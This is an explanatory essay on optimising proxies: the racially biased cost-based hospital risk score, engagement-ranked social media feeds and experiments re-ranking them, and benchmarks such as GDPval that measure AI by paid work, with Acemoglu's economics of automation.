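The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They looked at the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions |
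|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Choosing patients by illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share who were Black. The patients chosen by illness accounted for less of the total spending than those chosen by total cost, but almost as much of the avoidable spending. According to evidence the researchers cite, care management does not reduce every kind of cost and works mainly by preventing medical crises. A hospital that wanted only to save money would therefore have lost little by choosing patients by illness, and might have done best by choosing them by avoidable cost.

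This made it an easy case for redirection. The people who chose the label could correct it without giving up much, because it served even their own purposes badly. The case can't show whether firms would accept a fairer label that cost them money.

Cost was a natural choice for the algorithm to predict. Every insurance claim records it, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. The industry also compared products by how accurately they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms this way in 2016, so a developer who switched to predicting illness would probably have scored worse.

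After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted illness with predicted cost, without changing the data or the training process. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

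*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original finding comes from one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's replication largely addresses the concern about a single centre. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) found the same bias in other models, which they trained to predict high spending from a nationally representative survey.

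### The company's reply

The *Science* paper did not name the manufacturer, but reporters soon identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Two New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

UnitedHealth thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The model did predict cost well, but the problem was that it predicted cost instead of illness. The company added that the score was only one of many things a hospital should consider, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

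Obermeyer and colleagues had already looked at how much doctors corrected the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 percent. Doctors may have had good reasons that the data do not record, but their choices did little to offset the racial gap.

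The researchers hoped that Optum would build the new label into a future version of the product. There seems to be no public account of whether it did.

### What a health label leaves out

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because someone who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses, however ill they are. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. Compared with a measure that also included people whose blood tests showed the disease, the model underestimated risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The 84 percent figure could have the same flaw, because it is based on diagnosed conditions.

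In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the case using artificial patient records that the original researchers had generated from the real ones and released. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and compared it with the recorded number among groups of similar patients. Overall the two matched almost exactly, at 1.35 and 1.36. But the converted score was 0.78 conditions too low for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, who made up a third of the data, and too high for everyone else. For the sickest 3 percent, it predicted 4.3 conditions, compared with 7.7 recorded.

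The cost-based score understated the illness of very sick patients of both races. Black patients were more likely than white patients to have high blood pressure (49 percent compared with 33 percent), and among patients with high blood pressure, the score understated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than white patients'. A hospital could reduce the disadvantage that comes from Black patients' higher rate of high blood pressure by correcting the score for all very sick patients, but that would not remove the racial gap among patients who have the condition.

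Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their label. Predicting illness instead of cost narrowed the overall racial gap by 0.47 conditions, leaving a gap of 0.13. The cost model overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, compared with 0.11 for the commercial score. A cost label favours whichever group has more spent on it for the same illness, which is not always the more powerful group. These results come from artificial records, so they may not hold exactly for the real patients. The team also point out that checking predictions against a recorded outcome can't reveal bias in that outcome.

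Some hospitals have only cost data. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) finds that leaving some information out of their models can make the models both fairer and better at finding sick patients. Suppose that people who live far from a hospital spend less on care but are no healthier. A model that includes where patients live will predict their spending more accurately but their illness less accurately. For hospitals that have several possible labels, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity. Its developers used it to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions with only 1,024 patient records. The method can help choose the least biased label, but only from those already recorded.

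None of these corrections creates more places. A better label changes which 3 percent of patients qualify automatically, but it doesn't address why there is room for only 3 percent, or why some people received less care than others who were equally sick. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, warn that when demographics influence nearly everything in the data, an algorithmic fix may "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". A critical theorist would say the same about the hospital. But the programme had to choose patients, and those who would gain a place under the health label have little reason to forgo it until the health system improves.

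### American rules since 2019

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, sex, age and other characteristics in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explicitly applied this ban to tools that support decisions about patients. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that the rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software, and tools used to determine who is eligible for care. Hospitals had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology reported before then that shifting priorities and a reorganisation at HHS had made it unclear how the department would enforce the rule.

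A federal court later struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. HHS's list of those parts in the Federal Register (2026) does not include the section on decision tools, and the department says the rest of the rule remains in force.

HHS has also narrowed what it counts as discrimination under an older law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. In 2026 it stopped using the disparate impact test, which treats a practice as discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). The test was made for cases like the cost label, because the software did not use race and there is no sign that anyone at Optum meant to disadvantage Black patients.

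Disclosure rules also required certified health-record software, from January 2025, to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offered, including who paid for the tool, what data it had learned from and how well it performed. HHS removed this requirement in a rule it finalised in October 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The department says the rule will reduce the burden on developers and healthcare providers, and most of it takes effect in late December.

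Losing the disclosures will make such tools harder to question, but the disclosures might not have exposed this problem. UnitedHealth spoke openly of a "cost model", and the model's performance figures would have looked good because it did predict cost well. To find the problem, somebody had to compare the scores with patients' illnesses, separately for Black and white patients. Hospitals have the records to do this themselves, and Obermeyer and colleagues have published their code.

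## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Hospitals could have switched from predicting cost to predicting illness without giving up much. Social media companies face a harder choice, because their revenue depends on what they optimize for. Platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and X (Twitter until 2023) rank posts mainly by how likely each user is to react to them. Critics say this makes public argument angrier. Researchers have recently tested this claim, and some possible remedies, by reordering thousands of people's feeds without the companies' help.

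### From predictions to an order

Engagement means anything a user does with a post, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching to the end. For every post that might go into a feed, the platform's software predicts the probability of each of these reactions. In the earlier notation, X is what the platform knows about the user and the post, and Y is whether the user reacted. The software then multiplies each probability p by a weight w, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

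score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe this formula in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, their account of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Real formulas often have hundreds more terms, including scores for a post's quality.

Suppose the software has to rank a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's post insulting one party's voters. A like is worth one point.

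| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 5 | Score if a comment is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Political insult | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

With the same predictions, the photograph ranks first at the lower comment weight and the insult ranks first at the higher one. The order flips once a comment counts for more than about eight likes. Somebody has to choose that weight, as with the penalty for a missed disease. The formula also counts a furious comment the same as a friendly one.

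### What advertisers pay for

Most users pay nothing for their feeds. Facebook sells their attention to advertisers, who provided nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020. The effective demand in this market therefore comes mostly from advertisers. A user who wants a calmer feed can leave, but she has no way to outbid them.

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) points out that a goal such as keeping people entertained is too vague to tell a computer which post to show next. Companies therefore use a chain of proxies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they set company-wide targets such as revenue or daily users, test new features by counting clicks and views, typically over one or two weeks, and rank posts with a formula that includes predicted clicks.

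The proxies do serve the companies' business. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users. The normal feeds also used quality scores and other adjustments, so these gaps aren't due to engagement predictions alone.

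### Facebook's new weights in 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would change its objective for its users' good. Mosseri (2018), then head of its News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would favour posts that started conversations and "meaningful interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Facebook (2018) reported that changes in the previous quarter, such as showing fewer viral videos, had already cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day, which SiliconANGLE (2018) put at about 5 percent.

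Internal documents later revealed a second motive, as Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The company began to count "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, with a points system. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other. Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights, according to an internal note quoted by CNN Business. Facebook replied that significant research had gone into the measure and that the company had tested several versions.

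The change helped Facebook's business. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the site, as Facebook had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved.

Facebook's new ranking also gave publishers and politicians a new target, and they adapted to it as Goodhart's law would suggest. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts now did best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent of its output because of the new ranking. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

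Publishers who had lost traffic had reason to complain, and political parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own conduct. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. But there is little evidence of the benefit Facebook had promised. The company surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. Another test found a 0.5 percent increase in people reporting the highest level of satisfaction. Neither test could detect harm from parties writing nastier posts, because both groups saw posts from the same parties.

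Press coverage of the documents concentrated on the angry emoji, as in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The headline is accurate but incomplete. All the reaction emojis had the same weight, and the Cato Institute points out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero. The points for comments and reshares probably mattered more. Facebook's data scientists concentrated on reshares and proposed removing a term that promoted posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Early tests on political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

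Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend it. According to an employee who briefed him, he said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had switched to MSI in the name of well-being, and two years later protecting MSI was a reason to refuse a further improvement. But in 2021, after user surveys and public criticism, the company began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

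### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Angry posts might be common in a feed because of the ranking, or simply because the user follows angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter to separate these two causes in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's ranking had chosen and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The participants rated all the tweets in a random order. They judged the writer's emotions and their own, and said whether a political tweet attacked the other side and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

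The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 moderate.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feeling about the opposing side | −0.17 SD |
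| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

Users therefore liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but liked the political ones less than those they would have seen without any ranking.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, choosing from each person's twenty or so tweets the ten that the person said they most wanted to see. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. Nearly all the improvement, however, came from leaving out tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without shutting out the other side. But readers had not asked for that rule, which the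 researchers added themselves.

Twenty tweets is a small pool, and Twitter had picked about half of them for engagement, so the pool may have contained few civil posts from opponents. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

In a later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 with the users' general values, such as tradition or caring for others. They measured how closely the order of each person's values matched the order of values in posts, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). Posts from accounts people followed scored 0.30. The values the ranking promoted scored −0.15, and the mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

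Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats in particular tended to reply to posts that did not. Twitter's published formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may see more posts they disagree with. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the data on people's own reactions come from only 961 actions by 149 users, and the study did not test the effect of changing the weight.

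### Reordering feeds from outside

Until recently, researchers needed a platform's permission to test whether a different ranking would change people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) avoided this requirement with a browser extension that intercepted X's feed, sent it to a language model for scoring and reordered the posts, which took about three seconds when the feed first opened. They described the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 under a new title.

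The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as polarising. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study, with the first three days as a baseline. In one experiment, with 727 participants, the extension moved polarising posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529, it added more such posts.

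Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), so the true effect may be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. In short surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale, and the second about five points more, but neither difference in anger was detectable after the experiment ended. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

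Piccardi and colleagues found that showing people fewer polarising posts had no significant effect on engagement. People in that group liked 4.15 percent of posts, compared with 4.96 percent in the control group, and reshared 0.46 percent, compared with 0.74 percent. The finding offers companies limited reassurance, because these differences could be due to chance but would matter to a company if they were real.

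In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the Center for Human-Compatible AI invited researchers to submit alternative rankings for a larger trial. The organisers tested three of the entries and two rankings of their own. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the results in a paper of the same name. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five rankings or to a control group, and altered their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election.

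Two of the rankings promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth showed posts that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties, and a fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings.

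Taken together, the rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations (SD). The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warm toward their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's long-run growth in the United States of about 0.6 degrees a year, so the change equals two and a half years of polarisation. This comparison makes a small effect sound large, because the yearly growth is also small. The largest reductions came from the ranking that added news (0.044 SD) and the one that both promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042 SD).

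Only three of the ten main outcomes the team had registered in advance showed significant effects. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence. The effect on hostility was only just statistically significant, and the final survey drew only 3,739 responses. But all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

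Turning the ranking off seems to do less good than changing it. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to keep either X's ranked feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised users' engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed neither users' views nor their hostility to the other party. The researchers' explanation is that the ranking had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept arriving after it was off. The chronological feeds that Facebook and Instagram tested in 2020 contained 70 and 20 percent more posts from untrustworthy sources, respectively, than the ranked ones. The evidence on feeds therefore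 favours redirecting optimisation over giving it up, though the gains so far are small.

### Whether engagement shows what people want

Economists often infer what people want from what they do rather than what they say, and call this revealed preference. Someone may claim to want documentaries but watch quiz shows every evening. On this view, a platform that maximises engagement gives people what they really want, while its critics want to give them what is good for them. The view has some support, since people spend more time with ranked feeds and, according to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 1 to 10 percent of Twitter's users opted out of theirs.

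But people's choices also depend on which option is the default. When Meta, Facebook's parent company, let users hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 percent chose to. When it hid the numbers by default, 35 percent left them hidden. So neither figure measures how many people prefer not to see likes. The low opt-out rate on Twitter doesn't measure how many people prefer the ranked feed either, because that feed was the default.

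People also react to posts they don't want more of. When a person replies angrily to an insult, her reply shows only that the insult provoked her, but the platform ranks posts as if she wanted another. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Unlike the quiz-show viewer, who enjoys the show, the users in the Twitter audit didn't want the political tweets that the ranking put in their feeds.

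Stated preferences also have problems. Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Few users answer surveys, so platforms have to predict what everybody else would say. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4 percent of the variation. A company can also look for a question that produces the answers it wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

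Even a perfect measure of what each reader wants would leave out the effects on other people. Some people want to read attacks on their neighbours, and the neighbours can be harmed as a result. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranking that added news reduced hostility more than any other, but it also made users' experience worse by 0.068 SD. A platform that wants less hostility may therefore have to overrule some of its users, and someone must decide when. The researchers' choices are also open to dispute. Piccardi and colleagues counted opposition to cooperation between the parties as a warning sign, but a voter who thinks the other party is dangerous may see refusing to cooperate as a duty.

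### Who could change the ranking, and the price

Only the companies can change the feed for everyone. Individuals can install a browser extension, but it won't work on their phones, where they do most of their scrolling. Researchers can test alternative rankings, but recruiting and paying participants costs about $50,000 per ranking.

The platforms would mainly lose users' time. The rankings in the Challenge reduced active use by an average of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. Facebook has accepted a larger loss before. At the end of 2017 it gave up 50 million hours of use a day, or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. That is almost six times the loss in the trial, although the trial covered only desktop use. X might gain time, which suggests that its existing ranking was not the best available even for keeping people on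 the site.

The loss of engagement may also shrink with time. YouTube once demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising. Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month and less active after two years. A company that tests a new ranking for only one or two weeks will tend to see the early loss but not the later gain.

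A language model would also have to read the posts, which takes computing power, although a platform could score each post once for all its readers. The effect on publishers is harder to predict. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform changes, because publishers and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively. They might also learn to write posts that score as compassionate but aren't.

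## AI measured by the paid work it can do

Social media companies optimise for attention because advertisers pay for it. The developers of the most capable AI systems earn money largely from customers who want work done, and they increasingly judge progress by how much paid work a system can do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

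This wording leaves open whether "most" refers to hours, tasks or wages. The work need not be paid, since economists can value unpaid work at what it would cost to hire someone to do it. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), restates the company's mission without repeating the definition, and suggests that governments may need "new economic models" so that everyone can share in the gains. But developers still compare their systems on tests whose tasks are chosen according to what people earn for doing them.

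### How GDPval picks and grades tasks

OpenAI named its benchmark GDPval after gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Within each sector, it ranks occupations by total wages, roughly the number of workers times their average pay, and selects the top five that are mostly knowledge work. An occupation counts as mostly knowledge work if at least 60 percent of its tasks, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency, can be done on a computer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified each task.

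OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) covers 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year, including lawyers, software developers, nurses, concierges and private detectives. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The researchers valued each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage.

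Other professionals from the same occupation then judged whether the AI's work or a human expert's was better, without being told which was which. Two graders agreed about 71 percent of the time. The best system in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert on 47.6 percent of the 220 tasks in the published set. OpenAI also found that training an experimental version of GPT-5 raised its score. A company can therefore use GDPval as a target for training as well as a test, so the rule for choosing occupations can influence what the next model is good at.

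Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what an employer would save by trying the model first, having an expert check the result, and paying the expert to do the task from scratch if the result was not good enough. The expected cost is

E[C] = M + R + (1 − w)H

An expert cost $361 per task on average and took almost seven hours. Running GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, which made it 474 times cheaper. But checking its work cost $86, and the expert still had to do the whole task when that work wasn't good enough, which was 61 percent of the time. The expected cost of trying GPT-5 first was therefore about $307 per task, a saving of 15 percent. The older GPT-4o's work was good enough so rarely that trying it first slowed the experts down.

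As w approaches 1, the cost falls toward $87, and all but 76 cents of that pays the person who checks. At that point, the checker's pay is the only large expense left for an employer to cut.

### Whole projects from the freelance market

GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and end after one attempt. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built a harder test, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from 240 complete freelance projects. The projects include animations, architectural drawings and video games, and most came from freelancers who find clients through the website Upwork. Professionals had taken a median of 11.5 hours to complete a project, and the median cost was $200.

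An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. They judge whether it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's version and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass by majority vote. In the first round, agents often failed in basic ways, such as delivering an eight-second video to a client who had asked for eight minutes.

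| Date | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from a Chinese press report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), and covers only 218 projects because American export controls interrupted the test. Some of the improvement up to then came from how testers set up the agents. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. The testers also tried replacing the human judges with AI, but the AI judges overrated one model's work almost threefold. In November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

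Mazeika and colleagues also track "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of buying all 240 projects. This measure includes what clients save but not the fees freelancers lose, much as the workers' loss is left out of the accounts in Feenberg's assembly line example. The researchers wanted to give governments and workers advance notice of automation and did not intend autoflation as a goal. Anthropic now prints the automation rate on the page where it advertises the model.

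### Work that nobody pays for

The economist Arthur Pigou pointed out a century ago that national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper. The cooking and cleaning go on as before, but GDP includes them only while he pays her. Unpaid care at home for a child or a parent with dementia also adds nothing to the sector and wage totals that GDPval uses, however badly someone needs it.

Paid care is only slightly better represented. Nurses and social workers are on the list, but their tasks cover only what they write. Home health and personal care aides are missing, presumably because most of their work is physical. The Remote Labor Index also has gaps. Its builders started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that involved physical labour or results that take time to judge. They also excluded projects that require interacting with a client, such as tutoring, or working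 in a team. The final set covers 23 categories.

GDPval's rule about physical work excludes tasks such as lifting someone out of bed, and a developer can fairly say that testing them would be pointless, since a language model can't do them. But a good deal of unpaid care is paperwork, which a computer could help with. A daughter who looks after her father may spend her evenings appealing against an insurer's decision or comparing nursing homes. GDPval's rule about wages excludes these tasks because too few people earn enough money by doing them.

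None of the 14 tests that Anthropic lists for Claude Fable 5.2 concerns teaching or care. This omission may do limited harm, because skills carry over. A model that learns to write legal briefs will probably write better insurance appeals too. Skills carry over less when care requires something the benchmarks don't measure, such as patiently explaining the same thing for the tenth time or noticing that the person asking is exhausted.

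### Acemoglu on the direction of research

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, thinks developers are wrong to aim for AI that matches or outperforms people. He made the case in the lead essay of *Redesigning AI*, a 2021 *Boston Review* forum whose respondents included Erik Brynjolfsson, Aaron Benanav, and Rediet Abebe with Maximilian Kasy. The essay, excerpted as *The AI road not taken*, compares two uses of AI in schools. Software can grade essays and deliver lessons in place of a teacher. It can also show the teacher, during the lesson, which pupils are stuck and on what, so that she can adapt her teaching to each one. The second use gives teachers new tasks and makes them more productive, so schools have a reason to hire more of them.

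He gives several reasons why companies would neglect the second kind of tool even if it were worth more to society. Much of the benefit goes to workers, as higher wages, and to other firms that later find ways to use the new skills, so the inventor cannot charge for it. Researchers crowd into whichever approach is ahead, which makes a better one hard to develop. They also follow their field's norms about what is exciting, and in AI those norms favour matching human beings. The values stated in machine-learning papers give this last point some support, since performance came first and hardly anyone discussed harm.

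American tax rules push in the same direction. In a 2021 article for the IMF, Acemoglu reports that labour has paid an effective tax rate of more than 25 percent over the past 40 years, while the tax code has always treated capital more favourably. Suppose a worker wants to take home $30 for an hour's work and a machine can do the same work for $36 before tax. If tax makes up 25 percent of what the employer pays for labour and 5 percent of what it pays for machinery (an invented figure), the worker costs $40 and the machine about $38. The employer buys the machine, although it uses more resources than the worker would. With equal tax rates, the employer would hire the worker.

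The example depends on the two costs being close. When a model does for 76 cents what a professional does for $361, equal tax rates will not change the employer's choice unless checking and correcting the model's work uses up most of the difference. Tax reform would therefore affect marginal cases of automation more than the cheapest and most capable systems.

Acemoglu's evidence that research has gone in the wrong direction is mostly indirect. He points out that total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that doesn't come from using more labour or capital, grew by almost 2 percent a year in the United States between 1920 and 1970 and by little more than 0.5 percent a year over the three decades before his essay. Slow growth suggests that the market was not choosing technologies very well, but it has other possible causes, and it doesn't show that tools for teachers would have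 done better. In *Are we encouraging the wrong AI?*, Somers quotes Acemoglu and his co-author Pascual Restrepo as admitting that "we currently lack definitive evidence" that money is going to the wrong kind of AI.

Acemoglu has since directed the argument at AGI itself. In an August 2026 article for *Nature*, published in French as *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d'intelligence artificielle générale*, he blames leading companies for obsessively pursuing AGI and asks them to build tools that make human experience more valuable. A month earlier, in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (*The Atlantic*, 2026), he argued that 40 years of digital technology had widened inequality and that AI need not repeat this. He responds to complaints that AI systems are misaligned with human objectives by asking, "Which humans? Whose objectives?" (quoted by the economist Joshua Gans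 in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, 2026).

His forecasts are more modest than his warnings. He told Fortune (2026) in June that employers would profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term, raising GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent. A July 2026 essay, published in Chinese as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (虎嗅网, 2026), gives speech recognition as a precedent. Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95 percent accurate in 1997, but consumers gained almost nothing from it for twenty years because of takeovers, a poor choice of markets and compatibility problems. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of jobs lost. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index has more than doubled since July, so 5 percent now looks low unless employers are very slow to adopt what already works.

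### How automation and new tasks divide income

Acemoglu and Restrepo analyse these effects with a model that treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Payment for a task goes to workers if people do it and to the owners of capital if machines do. In the simplest version, every task receives an equal part of total income Y. If people do L tasks and machines do K, then

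labour's income = Y × L / (L + K)

Automation moves tasks from labour to capital. That lowers labour's share of income, but it also makes production cheaper, which raises output. Workers as a group gain only if the rise in output outweighs the fall in their share. New tasks that people do better than machines add to the work done by labour and raise its share again.

Suppose people do 60 tasks, machines do 40, and total income is $1,000. Employers automate ten tasks, and total income grows by 5 percent. Later, new occupations add 25 tasks for people, and total income grows to $1,150.

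| | Tasks done by people | Tasks done by machines | Labour's share | Labour's income | Capital's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% | $600 | $400 |
| After automation | 50 | 50 | 50% | $525 | $525 |
| After new tasks | 75 | 50 | 60% | $690 | $460 |

After automation the economy is richer, but workers have lost $75. To break even, they would have needed total income to grow by 20 percent, to $1,200. Automation that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces is therefore the worst kind for them, because it takes away tasks and adds little to total income. In this example, restoring labour's share after ten tasks are automated takes 25 new tasks, because each new task also increases the total number of tasks.

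According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, when machines took over farm work, labour's share fell in agriculture, but factories and offices created new manual and clerical jobs, and over two centuries wages grew roughly in line with productivity. In his 2023 slides, *Rethinking AI*, Acemoglu objects that digital technology has not created new tasks for the people it displaced, though he does not object to automation as such.

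Treating every task as equally paid is a simplification that affects the result. If automated tasks become very cheap and customers spend the savings on things only people can provide, such as live music or a carer's time, labour's share falls by less than in the table and may even rise.

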